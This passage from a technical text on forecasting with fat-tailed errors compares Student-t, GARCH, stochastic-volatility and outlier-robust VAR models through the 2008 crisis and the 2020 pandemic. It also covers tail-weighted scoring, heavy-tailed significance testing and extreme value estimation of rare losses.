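Cheng and colleagues combine several values of ν instead of choosing one. They take a pool of candidates, such as 1, 3, 5, 8, 12, 15, 20 and 30, estimate a scale for each, and weight each pair of ν and scale by how much probability density it gave to past outcomes. They find that a pool of just 1 and 3, or 1, 3 and 5, works well if the forecaster already has strong evidence of heavy tails. This seems the most sensible of the three approaches for intervals, because the far tail then reflects the uncertainty about ν.

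### When ν is 4 or less, or 2 or less

If the degrees of freedom ν are 4 or less, the squared errors have infinite variance, which makes the sample standard deviation unreliable. Estimating the scale s by maximum likelihood and converting it to a standard deviation is safer.

When ν is 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite and the conversion formula no longer works. The forecaster can still calculate the interval by multiplying the Student-t quantile by the scale. For ν = 2 the 95% and 99% multipliers are 4.3 and 9.9, and for ν = 1 they are 12.7 and 63.7. At ν = 1 the mean doesn't exist either, so the centre of the interval is a median.

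As ν falls towards 2, the standard deviation becomes a misleading guide to interval width even before it becomes infinite. With ν = 2.1, a correct 95% interval reaches only about 0.9 standard deviations on each side. The usual rule of two standard deviations for 95% coverage would make the interval more than twice as wide as it should be.

### GARCH with Student-t shocks

Bollerslev (1987), in *A Conditionally Heteroskedastic Time Series Model for Speculative Prices*, combined changing volatility with fat-tailed shocks. The variance follows the same GARCH recursion as before. The day's error is then

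error = σ × √((ν − 2)/ν) × T

where σ is the standard deviation forecast for that day and T is a draw from the standard Student-t distribution. The square root keeps σ equal to the standard deviation, so this version needs ν above 2.

Bollerslev fitted the model to daily exchange rates of the pound and the German mark against the dollar, from March 1980 to January 1985, and to five monthly US stock indices from 1947 to 1984. The table shows four of the seven series. The last column gives the kurtosis of the shocks implied by the estimated ν.

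| Series | Estimated ν | Kurtosis of returns | Kurtosis after dividing by σ | Kurtosis implied by ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British pound | 8.1 | 4.81 | 4.63 | 4.45 |
| German mark | 13.9 | 4.21 | 3.76 | 3.61 |
| S&P 500 | 7.2 | 4.06 | 3.89 | 4.88 |
| Consumer goods stocks | 6.2 | 5.70 | 4.32 | 5.71 |

Dividing the pound's returns by their changing volatility removed little of their excess kurtosis. With Bollerslev's estimates for the pound, α = 0.057 and β = 0.921, normal shocks would give the returns a kurtosis of only about 3.5. The tests rejected normal shocks for all seven series and constant variance for all but the index of capital goods stocks, so the other six needed both fat-tailed shocks and changing volatility.

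For the pound, the 99% interval reaches 2.90 daily standard deviations instead of the normal distribution's 2.58. The estimates of ν are rough even with long records. Bollerslev estimated 1/ν from almost 38 years of monthly S&P 500 data, and two standard errors on either side of the estimate correspond to a ν between about 4 and 34.

Modelling shocks with a Student-t distribution can also improve the estimates of the volatility model's parameters. In simulations by Fonseca and colleagues with ν = 3 and 500 observations, the mean squared error of the parameter that lets volatility respond unevenly to past shocks was 5.90 under the normal model and 0.40 under the Student-t model. With ν = 6, the two models had nearly the same error, at 0.18 and 0.16.

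### Little gain in forecasting volatility

These advantages have not clearly improved volatility forecasts. In *A practical guide to volatility forecasting through calm and storm*, Brownlees, Engle and Kelly compared models in the GARCH family on stock indices and exchange rates. For the S&P 500, they forecast volatility from 2001 to 2008, one day to one month ahead, first with normal and then with Student-t shocks. Their *Online Appendix* gives the percentage improvement from the switch. Nobody observes true volatility, so they judged the forecasts against two substitutes: squared daily returns and the more precise "realized variance", which is calculated from prices within the day. TARCH and EGARCH are versions of GARCH that let falling prices raise volatility more than rising prices do.

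| Model | Squared returns, 1 day | Squared returns, 1 month | Realized variance, 1 day | Realized variance, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH | −0.2% | +0.8% | −3.2% | +0.4% |
| TARCH | 0.0% | +1.2% | −2.8% | −0.2% |
| EGARCH | −0.9% | +4.2% | −26.7% | +1.1% |

Switching to Student-t errors made no difference to one-day-ahead forecasts or made them worse. At one month, some gains were statistically significant, but most were small. Brownlees and colleagues suggest that the Student-t likelihood may give a more robust estimate of long-run variance because it gives less weight to extremes.

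This result is weaker evidence against the Student-t distribution than it may seem. A volatility forecast predicts only σ, and with enough data a normal likelihood can estimate the variance equation well even when the shocks are not normal. The comparison did not score the 99% intervals, where the Student-t distribution's larger multiplier matters most.

Other results are mixed. Fonseca and colleagues forecast the variance of the Dow Jones index from June to December 2008. The normal model generally did best, but the Student-t model did better in the most volatile periods. Michaelides and Poudyal (2023), in *Good risk measures, bad statistical assumptions, ugly risk forecasts*, report that a Student-t autoregression forecast risk better than the models banks commonly use, including GARCH with Student-t shocks. Their model also lets the variance follow a trend over time, so the improvement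 may not come from the Student-t distribution.

### When a large error is the start of something

Discounting large errors is justified only if they are accidents. Suppose the wholesaler adds 0.3 × w × e to its expected level of sales each month, with ν = 5 and a fixed scale. If a strike leaves one month's sales ten scale units below the forecast, this rule lowers the next forecast by 0.17 units. Without the weight w, it would lower the forecast by 3 units, just as sales return to normal.

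If the wholesaler has instead lost a large customer and sales stay ten units lower, the unweighted rule closes half the gap in two months and the weighted rule takes 24, ignoring other noise. The two cases look identical in the first month, so no choice of ν can be right for both. A run of large errors with the same sign suggests that the change is lasting, and a forecaster who sees one should reconsider the level by hand or use a model that allows for breaks.

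Ayala, Blazsek and Licht (2022) apply a weighted update of this kind to US GDP growth, where a single extreme quarter may or may not mark a lasting change, and to the volatility of a stock fund. Ordinary GARCH with Student-t shocks gives extreme errors less weight when the forecaster estimates α and β, but it still updates the variance with the full squared error. In the earlier GARCH example, an error of −4 raised the variance from 1.00 to 2.50. With the weighted square and ν = 5, the variance rises only to 1.41. The smaller increase prevents an overreaction to a freak day, but it also means the intervals widen more slowly at the start of a crisis.

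### Skewed, generalized error and stable distributions

The Student-t distribution is symmetric, so both tails are equally heavy. Stock returns and many economic series have larger falls than rises. For these series, a symmetric interval will miss too often on one side and too rarely on the other, even if its overall coverage is right.

| Distribution | Allows skewness | Far tail | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
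| Student-t | no | power law | finite if ν is above 2 |
| Skewed Student-t | yes | power law | finite if ν is above 2 |
| Generalized error | no | thinner than any power law | always finite |
| Stable | yes | power law with an index below 2 | infinite |

One common skewed version multiplies the width of the Student-t curve's left half by 1/γ and that of its right half by γ. Even with a mild skew of γ = 0.9, and with ν = 5, an extreme fall is about 3.5 times as likely as an equally extreme rise. Both tails still have the same tail index, and versions with a separate index for each tail need even more data.

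The generalized error distribution, or power-exponential distribution, includes the normal and the Laplace as special cases. Taylor (1992) examines it beside the Student-t family and considers the statistical drawbacks of adding a parameter for kurtosis. The two families can be hard to tell apart in the range where there are data. For example, a 99% interval reaches 3.26 standard deviations under the Laplace distribution and 3.12 under a Student-t with ν = 5. But an error larger than 10 standard deviations is about 70 times as likely under that Student-t as under the Laplace.

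Stable distributions are attractive in theory because they are the only possible limits for suitably scaled sums of many independent, identically distributed variables. The normal distribution is the only one with finite variance. Most of the others have no simple formula for the density, so Mittnik and Paolella had to approximate it numerically. They compared stable and Student-t shocks on their five exchange rates. By likelihood, the Student-t fitted the pound and the Canadian dollar better, the stable distribution fitted the yen much better, and the two were almost tied for the mark and the Swiss franc. On a measure that gives more weight to the tails, the stable distribution did better for every currency except the pound.

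The stable and Student-t families give very different estimates of the same tail. For the yen, the estimated tail index is 1.8 with stable shocks and 5.5 with Student-t shocks. Far into the tail, doubling the size of a shock therefore divides its probability by about 3.5 in the stable model and by about 45 in the Student-t model. In each family, a single parameter shapes both the middle of the distribution and the tail, and most of the data lie in the middle. The estimated index therefore depends partly on which family the forecaster chose, which is one reason to study the largest errors separately with extreme value theory.

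## Did fat-tailed models forecast better through 2008 and 2020?

Models with fat-tailed errors gave far more probability to the worst months of 2008 and 2020 than models with normal errors did. Over several decades, though, they forecast only slightly better than models with normal errors and changing volatility, and some did a little worse in calm periods.

Most of the evidence comes from vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict each of several variables, such as output, inflation and interest rates, from recent values of all of them. Forecasters usually estimate VARs with Bayesian methods, which use prior assumptions to keep the many coefficients from fitting noise. Chan (2023), in *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility*, calls Bayesian VARs the workhorse of macroeconomic forecasting.

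The usual way to let volatility change in a VAR is stochastic volatility, in which the logarithm of each error variance follows a random walk:

log variance this month = log variance last month + random change

In a stochastic volatility model, the variance has random shocks of its own, while a GARCH variance responds only to past errors. Once the month's variance is known, the error is normal in the plain version of the model and Student-t in the fat-tailed version.

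These models produce density forecasts, which give a probability distribution for the outcome, and researchers grade them with two scores. The log score is the logarithm of the forecast density at the actual outcome, and higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws, and lower is better. One huge miss can greatly worsen an average log score, but the CRPS grows only in proportion to the size of the miss.

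### Two comparisons around 2008

Clark and Ravazzolo (2012), in *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models with Alternative Specifications*, forecast US GDP growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate up to eight quarters ahead. They did this for every quarter from early 1985 to mid-2011, using the GDP and price data available at the time. The table shows the gain in average log score over a VAR with constant variance.

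| Variable | Normal shocks, 1 quarter | Student-t, ν = 5, 1 quarter | Normal shocks, 8 quarters | Student-t, ν = 5, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Inflation | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Unemployment | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.42 |
| Interest rate | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.25 |

All four columns include stochastic volatility. Clark and Ravazzolo conclude that the plain version dominates the alternatives, but its lead over the fat-tailed version is small and inconsistent. The Student-t model with 15 degrees of freedom scored slightly better than the plain one on three of the four variables at the one-quarter horizon. The two are hard to distinguish on the CRPS. The gain from letting volatility vary over time is much clearer. A VAR with fat tails and constant volatility was clearly less accurate than one with stochastic volatility.

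The financial crisis reversed even that gain for a few quarters. The US economy had been unusually stable since the mid-1980s, a period economists call the Great Moderation, so the stochastic volatility model's forecasts had narrowed. The constant-variance model scored better when the recession came because data from the turbulent 1970s had kept its forecasts wide.

Chiu, Mumtaz and Pinter (2015), in *Forecasting with VAR Models*, reached a more favorable conclusion about fat tails. They used monthly US data on industrial production, inflation, a short-term interest rate and the S&P 500, and re-estimated four models every month from January 1970 to September 2010. The next table gives the percentage improvement in log score over a constant-variance normal VAR for forecasts six months ahead.

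| Variable | Student-t shocks only | Stochastic volatility only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 35% | −24% | 29% |
| Inflation | 47% | 36% | 62% |
| S&P 500 returns | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| Interest rate | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The three models performed almost equally well for industrial production one month ahead, with gains of 25% to 27%. Their point forecasts were also hard to distinguish at any horizon.

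The difference was largest in September 2008, when industrial production fell by 4.3%. Monthly growth in the sample averaged 0.23%, with a standard deviation of 0.83%, so the fall was 5.46 standard deviations below the mean. A fall that large should happen about once in 3.5 million years under a normal distribution, but about once in 190 years under a Student-t distribution with ν = 5. In the forecasts that Chiu and colleagues had made three months earlier, the outcome had practically no probability under the two models with normal shocks, but it lay within the left tail of both Student-t forecasts. A smaller fall of about 2% around the turn of the year was within the range of all four models' forecasts.

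### Why the two results differ

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers calculated the log score. Clark and Ravazzolo used an approximation that depends only on the mean and variance of each forecast. Suppose two forecasts have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, but one is normal and the other is Student-t with ν = 5. If the outcome is 5.46 standard deviations below the mean, the exact log score is −15.8 for the normal forecast and −7.9 for the Student-t. The approximation gives both −15.8, so fatter tails alone cannot improve a forecast's score.

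Chiu and colleagues estimated the whole density, but their method may exaggerate the penalty for assuming normal shocks. They worked from a finite number of simulated outcomes, so an actual outcome far beyond all of them can get an estimated density of zero and a log score of minus infinity. This happened to the normal constant-variance model for Germany, where prices fell by 2.07% in January 1991, and the other models therefore scored infinitely better. A normal density is never exactly zero, and one with the mean and standard deviation of German inflation in the sample would have given that month a very low but finite log score of about −36.

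The two comparisons also treated the degrees of freedom, ν, differently. Clark and Ravazzolo fixed ν at 5 for all four variables. Chiu and colleagues estimated it for each variable and found values around 4 or 5 for industrial production, but much higher ones for inflation and the interest rate, whose shocks were close to normal. Setting ν to 5 for a nearly normal series makes its forecasts worse, which fits the first table, where the Student-t model fell furthest behind on the interest rate one quarter ahead.

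Monthly data also contain more extreme values than quarterly data, because a collapse in one month is partly averaged away over a quarter. Clark and Ravazzolo did not include industrial production or stock returns, the variables for which Chiu and colleagues found the strongest evidence of fat tails.

Neither comparison supports using Student-t shocks with constant volatility. In British data, Chiu and colleagues found that the typical error in one-month interest-rate forecasts was almost 13 times as large with this combination as with the constant-variance normal model. They blame outliers such as July 1973, when the Bank of England raised its interest rate by four percentage points. Because the model had no other way to account for changes in volatility, it overestimated how fat the tails were. Adding stochastic volatility solved the problem. The model with both Student-t shocks and stochastic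 volatility fitted the data best in the United States and Canada, but stochastic volatility with normal shocks fitted better in Britain and Germany.

### US payrolls in April 2020

US payroll employment fell by about 15% between March and April 2020, nearly 16 times the previous record monthly fall. In the same month, emergency government payments raised real personal income by about 12%, three times the previous record. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, examined how these figures affected VARs with 16 monthly variables and data going back to 1959.

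With data through April, the constant-variance model forecast that payrolls would shrink at an annualized rate of 136% in May. This rate is in logarithms, so it can go below −100%, and it corresponds to a further fall of about 11% that month. Its forecasts for the next few months were between −64% and −124%, and its 68% interval eventually grew to at least 100 percentage points. A model with stochastic volatility forecast a rate of −17.8% for May, or a fall of about 1.5% that month. Payrolls rose in May, so both forecasts had the wrong sign, but the constant-variance model's error was far larger.

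A small example shows how a single month can do this. Suppose a series has a standard deviation of 1, and the best forecast of each value is 0.3 times the previous one. Least squares estimates this coefficient as

coefficient = Σ (previous value × current value) ÷ Σ (previous value)²

Over 100 ordinary months, the two sums are about 30 and 100, so the coefficient is 0.30. Then, after a month at 0, the series falls to −4 and, a month later, to −60. This last pair of values adds (−4) × (−60) = 240 to the first sum and (−4)² = 16 to the second, which raises the coefficient to 270/116, or 2.33. The next forecast is 2.33 × (−60), or about −140.

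| Treatment of the last month | Coefficient | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight as any other month | 2.33 | −140 |
| Left out of the estimation, or given very little weight | 0.30 | −18 |
| Treated as missing | 0.30 | −0.4 |

In the second row the coefficient is right again, but the forecast still starts from −60. In the third, the forecaster replaces −60 with its predicted value, 0.3 × (−4) = −1.2, and forecasts from there. Which of these two forecasts is better depends on whether the collapse carries over into the next month, and a forecaster in spring 2020 had no similar episode to learn from.

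### Dropping or rescaling the pandemic data

Schorfheide and Song suggested leaving the pandemic months out when estimating the parameters (the second row of the table). This is simple and prevents the worst distortions. But a forecaster who estimates the error variance only from data up to February 2020 gets intervals suited to calmer times, and also has to decide when to start using new data again.

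Lenza and Primiceri instead kept the pandemic data and let the error variance change. In their model, it is constant until March 2020, when the volatility of all variables rises together. Pandemic observations therefore get less weight in the estimation, and forecasts made during the pandemic can have wider intervals. The forecaster has to know when the unusual period began, which was obvious in 2020 but may not be in a milder crisis.

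Carriero and colleagues also tried treating an observation as missing if it was more than five times the interquartile range (the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles) from the median of its series. This gave reasonable point forecasts, but in most cases the intervals were very narrow because the model did not allow for another outlier. Adding a separate dummy variable for every month since March 2020, so that none of those months affected the other coefficients, made the intervals narrower still.

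### Separating temporary from lasting volatility

A stochastic volatility model automatically gives extreme months less weight because it estimates a high variance for them. The weakness of the plain version is that it treats every change in volatility as permanent, so after a huge error, its best forecast is that volatility will stay just as high.

To avoid this, Carriero and colleagues divide each variable's volatility into three parts. Leaving out the correlations between variables, the error is

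error = σ × o × q × z

where z is a standard normal shock.

- σ is the lasting part of volatility, and its logarithm follows a random walk.
- o is 1 in ordinary months. In a rare outlier month, it takes a random value between 2 and 20.
- q varies independently from month to month in such a way that q × z has a Student-t distribution.

They call the model with all three parts SVO-t and the one without q SVO. Each model estimates the probability of an outlier for each variable, so the forecaster does not have to specify which months are outliers. In SVO, the probability was about 3.2% a month for real income, or once in two and a half years, and 1.1% for payrolls, or once in seven or eight years. Large outliers were less frequent in SVO-t because the Student-t part accounted for many of them. About half of the variables had an estimated ν of 3, the lowest value the model allowed, so their true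 tails may be even fatter.

The next table shows the estimated volatility of payroll errors in 2020, in annualized percentage points. It was below 10 in every model before the pandemic.

| Model | Peak volatility | Peak of the lasting part |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic volatility | about 60 | about 60 |
| SVO-t | about 90 | about 12 |
| Extreme values treated as missing | about 8 | about 8 |

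SVO-t gave April the highest volatility of the three models but assigned most of it to a single outlier. Divided by 12 to give monthly figures, the lasting part of the volatility was about 5 percentage points a month in the plain model and 1 in SVO-t. If no new outlier occurred, a 68% interval for the following month would extend roughly that far on each side of the point forecast. The two models' point forecasts were similar.

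In 2020, a simpler model with stochastic volatility and Student-t shocks, but no separate large outliers, produced some intervals close to those of SVO-t and others that were wider. Before the pandemic, it was a close alternative to the outlier model, according to an earlier version of the same paper (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2021).

### Results by period

Carriero and colleagues compared the models by adding up the log scores of each model's one-month forecasts for all 16 variables together. The figures are each model's total minus the total for plain stochastic volatility, so a positive number means the model fit better.

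| Period | SVO-t | SVO | Extremes missing | Constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1984 | +8 | +33 | +17 | −250 |
| 1985–2007 | −42 | −10 | −7 | −385 |
| 2008–2014 | +22 | +30 | −56 | −236 |
| March 2020 to February 2021 | +225 | +233 | −740 | −8,167 |
| July 2020 to February 2021 | +3 | −1 | −66 | −618 |
| All, 1975 to February 2021 | +244 | +335 | −783 | −9,200 |

Plain stochastic volatility fitted best in the calm years from 1985 to 2007, and the outlier models did better in each of the more turbulent periods. The last two rows for the pandemic overlap, and the difference between them shows that SVO-t gained 222 points in the four months from March to June 2020, or 91% of its total advantage over 46 years. From 2008 to 2014, its advantage was 22 points, or about a quarter of a point a month spread over 16 variables.

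Carriero and colleagues also compared SVO-t with plain stochastic volatility in forecasts from 1975 to 2017, a period that ends before the pandemic. The two models' point forecasts were about equally accurate. The table gives the change in CRPS, where a negative number is an improvement.

| Variable | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real income | −1% | −6% | −15% |
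| Industrial production | 0% | −4% | −12% |
| S&P 500 returns | 0% | −3% | −10% |
| Payrolls | −1% | −3% | −9% |
| Consumer prices | +1% | 0% | −3% |
| Unemployment rate | 0% | 0% | −2% |
| 10-year interest rate | +1% | 0% | +1% |

A model of sudden outliers helps most two years ahead, probably because the plain model can fit outliers only through large changes in lasting volatility, and it then projects equally large changes into the future. If the log variance changes each month by a normally distributed amount with variance φ, the expected variance after h months is e^(hφ/2) times its current level. With φ = 0.10, it more than triples in 24 months. With φ = 0.03, it rises by only 43%. Chiu and colleagues found the same tendency in industrial production, where the estimated volatility fluctuated much more without Student-t shocks. This tendency could also help to explain why stochastic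 volatility did so badly in Clark and Ravazzolo's eight-quarter forecasts of unemployment. In those forecasts, pulling volatility back towards a fixed average reduced the loss against the constant-variance model from 0.71 to 0.12 or less, a bigger improvement than Student-t shocks gave.

SVO fitted the data better than SVO-t, but Carriero and colleagues recommend SVO-t because it had slightly better CRPS values at long horizons. They note that the log score is much more sensitive than the CRPS to outcomes in the tails. A forecaster who cares mostly about disasters could reasonably choose SVO instead.

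### Skewness and more flexible errors

In all these models, an extreme fall is as likely as an equally extreme rise. Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, drop this assumption by writing each error as

error = d × |u| + e

where u is standard normal and e is normal with changing variance. If d is negative, large falls are more likely than large rises, and d itself changes over time. Volatility and skewness can also affect the later level of the economy, so a rise in downside risk can lower the growth forecast.

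They tested the model on quarterly US data starting in 1875, with forecasts from 1975 onward. On a version of the CRPS that emphasizes the tails, it beat a model with changing volatility but no skewness by 8% to 18% for inflation and by 6% to 16% for the gap between corporate and government bond yields. Its results for output were erratic. Its tail-weighted log score was 31% better one quarter ahead but 162% worse two quarters ahead.

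In the pandemic, the full model's weighted log score for output was 1,108 points higher than that of a restricted version, or about 222 points a quarter. Skewness changes over time in both versions, but only the full model lets volatility and skewness affect the level of output, so the gain comes from that link. A difference of hundreds of points in a quarter means that the restricted model assigned almost no probability density to the outcomes, so a few observations must account for most of the total gain.

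In *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks*, Huber and Koop (2023) build the errors from a mixture of normal distributions instead of choosing a family of distributions. The mixture can be skewed or fat-tailed or have several peaks, and they estimate from the data how many components matter. They add stochastic volatility because the mixture draws each period's component independently, which makes it poorly suited to gradual changes. They report that the flexible errors are particularly useful in periods such as the financial crisis and the pandemic.

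### The forecaster's dilemma

Fat-tailed models are meant for extreme events, but judging them only on those events can be badly misleading. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues showed in 2017 that if evaluators look only at the occasions when a disaster happened, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster every time. They called this the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose monthly growth, in standard units, always follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One forecaster knows this and forecasts that distribution every month. A second always forecasts a crash, with a mean of −3 and the same standard deviation. Growth below −2 occurs in about 2.3% of months.

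| Score | Correct forecaster | Crash forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average log score, all months | −1.42 | −5.92 |
| Average log score, only months below −2 | −3.79 | −1.17 |
| Tail-weighted CRPS, all months (lower is better) | 0.008 | 0.59 |

The crash forecaster easily wins a comparison limited to the bad months, even though the other forecaster had the right distribution. This comparison is misleading because it selects months by their outcome. Selecting them by something known beforehand, such as high volatility in the previous month, avoids this problem because a forecaster could have used the same information.

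The last row uses a score that emphasizes the tail without discarding the ordinary months. The CRPS can also be written as an integral over thresholds x. For each threshold, it compares the forecast probability F(x) of an outcome at or below x with what happened:

weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) × (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{outcome ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome was at or below x and 0 otherwise. In the example, the weight w(x) is 1 for thresholds below −2 and 0 elsewhere. The crash forecaster now receives a penalty in every ordinary month for giving a crash too much probability.

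Multiplying the log score by a weight that depends on the outcome does not work the same way. A weight of 1 for outcomes below −2 and 0 otherwise gives the misleading second row again. Ferreira and colleagues cite a method of this kind for their weighted scores, but they also cite the sounder approach for the CRPS, so their CRPS results are the better evidence.

The comparisons for 2008 and 2020 are open to a milder form of the same objection, since researchers chose those months because of what happened in them. The fairest response is to count the losses in calm periods as well. From 1985 to 2007, SVO-t fell 42 points behind plain stochastic volatility, or 0.15 points a month. At that rate, it would take about 120 years of calm to cancel the 222 points it gained between March and June 2020. SVO lost less in the calm years, and its 2020 gain would take more than 500 years to cancel. The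 outlier models are therefore worth using even if a shock like 2020 comes only once a century, but the estimate of the gain comes from one event.

### Testing forecasts when losses have fat tails

Researchers usually check whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance with the Diebold-Mariano test. For each period, they subtract one model's loss, such as its squared error or CRPS, from the other's. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

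DM = average loss difference ÷ standard error of the average

If the two models are equally accurate in the long run, the test statistic should fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. The 5% figure comes from the central limit theorem, which requires the differences between the models' losses to have finite variance.

Fat-tailed errors can easily break this condition, especially with squared losses. If errors have a tail index of α, then

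P(error² > x) = P(|error| > √x) ≈ C × x^(−α/2)

so squaring halves the tail index. Errors with an index of 3, a common estimate for stock returns, produce squared errors with an index of 1.5 and an infinite variance. Volatility forecasts are even more exposed, because the quantity to be forecast is already a square. Squaring the forecast error halves the index again, to 0.75, and then even the average loss is infinite.

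In *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) simulated the test 10,000 times for each case, using loss differences with a true mean of zero and infinite variance. The table shows the percentage of trials in which a nominal 5% test wrongly indicated a difference. Each trial used 1,000 forecasts, except in the last column.

| Tail index of the loss differences | Symmetric | Skewed | Skewed, 100,000 forecasts |
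|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.9% | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| 1.3 | 6.1% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| 1.9 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The error rate therefore reaches about 70% only when the tail index is close to 1 and the differences are strongly skewed. When the differences are symmetric, the test works tolerably well even at an index of 1.1.

Skewed differences in loss can make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose model A does better than model B by 1 unit in 999 months out of 1,000 and worse by 999 units in the remaining one. Their average losses are equal, but a record of 500 months has a 61% chance of missing the bad month. Model A then does better in every month of the record, and the estimated standard error is zero because the record contains no large loss. A long enough record would fix the problem in this example. If the losses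 have a power-law tail with infinite variance, no record is long enough, because there are always rarer and larger losses that it is too short to contain. A comparison between a normal and a fat-tailed model can be similar, with small differences in most months and a very large one in a crisis.

Frederiksen and colleagues recommend subsampling, which means recalculating the test statistic on many short stretches of the record and using the spread of those values, instead of ±1.96, to decide what counts as unusual. This requires no estimate of the tail index. In the skewed simulations with 1,000 forecasts, subsampling reduced the rate of false findings from 18% to 8% when the tail index was 1.5, but only from 71% to 50% when it was 1.1.

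They then applied both tests to ten forecasts of the 5% value at risk for the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar, using 6,333 days of data from 2000 to 2025. By the standard test, one GARCH-based model was significantly better than each of its nine competitors. With subsampling, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that simple forecasts from a rolling window of past returns were as good as the more sophisticated ones. The simple forecasts may still be worse, but 26 years of daily data are not enough to show it.

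SVO-t's gains from 1975 to 2017 are less vulnerable to this problem because they are measured with the CRPS, which does not square the errors. Carriero and colleagues used a Diebold-Mariano test and found that most of the larger gains at 24 months were highly significant. But those 43 years contain only about 21 separate two-year periods, so the exact significance levels deserve some caution too.

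## How much can past data say about the tail?

Ten years of daily data are enough to estimate the size of a loss that occurs on one day in 100. For a loss that occurs once in 40 years, the estimate depends mostly on what the forecaster assumes about the shape of the tail, and reasonable assumptions can give estimates that differ by a factor of two. Sample kurtosis isn't enough to determine which assumption is right, because a single day can account for most of it.

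### Kurtosis from a single day

The kurtosis of a sample cannot be much larger than the number of observations. It is highest when all the observations but one are equal, and for n observations it is then

maximum kurtosis = n − 2 + 1/(n − 1)

The size of the odd observation cancels out, so even the worst strike could not have raised the figure for the wholesaler's twelve months above 10.1. The dock strike gave 6.27.

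Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, drew a million values from a power-law distribution whose true kurtosis is infinite. The sample kurtosis was about a million, so it reflected little except the number of draws.

Real prices can come close to this. Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, calculated how much of the sum of fourth powers came from the largest observation in each of 43 series of daily price changes. For 10,000 observations from a normal distribution, the share should be about 0.6%.

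| Series | Years of data | Kurtosis | Share from the largest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 46 | 160.3 | 94% |
| S&P 500 | 56 | 38.2 | 79% |
| Crude oil | 26 | 29.0 | 79% |
| Nikkei (Japanese stocks) | 23 | 52.6 | 72% |
| Yen against the dollar | 38 | 9.7 | 27% |
| British pound against the dollar | 38 | 6.9 | 5% |
| Wheat | 49 | 5.6 | 2% |

The S&P 500's largest one-day move must be that of October 19, 1987, when the index fell 20%. That works out to about 25 standard deviations, assuming 250 trading days a year. Without that day, the kurtosis over the 56 years would be about 9 instead of 38.

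Silver, the S&P 500, crude oil and the Nikkei are among the most extreme cases. The median share across the 43 series is 12%, and one day supplied more than half of the total in only seven of them. But longer records don't reliably solve the problem. If the tail index is 3, the fourth powers have a tail index of 3/4, and the sum of many such values averages only about four times the largest one, no matter how many there are.

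The kurtosis of annual data can also depend on which month each year starts in. White, in *How Fat is a Fat Tail*, calculated annual US stock returns since 1870. Excess kurtosis was 5 when each year started in July and 0 when it started in August. The recovery from the Great Depression probably explains the difference. US stock prices more than doubled between July 1932 and July 1933 but rose by about 40% from August to August, so only the July series includes a year with such an extreme return.

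White also points out that 150 years of annual returns are just 150 independent observations. Only seven or eight of them lie below the 5% quantile, and any estimate beyond the worst 0.7% is an extrapolation.

### Extreme value theory, step by step

Extreme value theory extrapolates from only the largest observations, so the many ordinary days do not influence the estimated tail. In its most common version, the forecaster chooses a high threshold, fits a curve to the amounts by which losses exceed it, and uses the curve to estimate a more extreme quantile.

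Suppose a bank has 2,500 daily losses, or ten years of data, and chooses a threshold of 2%. Fifty losses, or 2% of all days, exceed the threshold, by 1 percentage point on average. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail index α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, losses have a maximum possible size.

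The bank estimates both parameters by maximum likelihood. Say it finds ξ = 1/3, which is a tail index of 3, and β = 0.667. To find the loss x that it should exceed with probability p, it multiplies the formula by the share of days above the threshold and solves for x:

x = threshold + (β/ξ) × [(share above threshold ÷ p)^ξ − 1]

For a loss that occurs on one day in 10,000, or once in 40 years, the share divided by p is 0.02/0.0001 = 200. The cube root of 200 is 5.85, so x = 2 + 2 × 4.85 = 11.7%.

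The next table repeats the calculation for other tails. In every column, 2% of days exceed the threshold and the average excess is 1 point.

| Loss exceeded on one day in | Exponential tail | α = 5 | α = 3 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (4 years) | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 (40 years) | 7.3% | 9.5% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| 100,000 (400 years) | 9.6% | 16.3% | 25.2% | 45.7% |

The tail index hardly affects the estimates within the ten-year record, but at one day in 100,000 it changes the estimate from 10% to 46%. Fifty excesses are too few to show which tail index is right. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√(number of excesses), which here is 1.33/√50, or 0.19. A 95% confidence interval for ξ is therefore about −0.04 to 0.70, which includes the values for all four tails. With a century of similar data and 500 excesses, the bank could narrow the tail index to between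 about 2.2 and 4.6.

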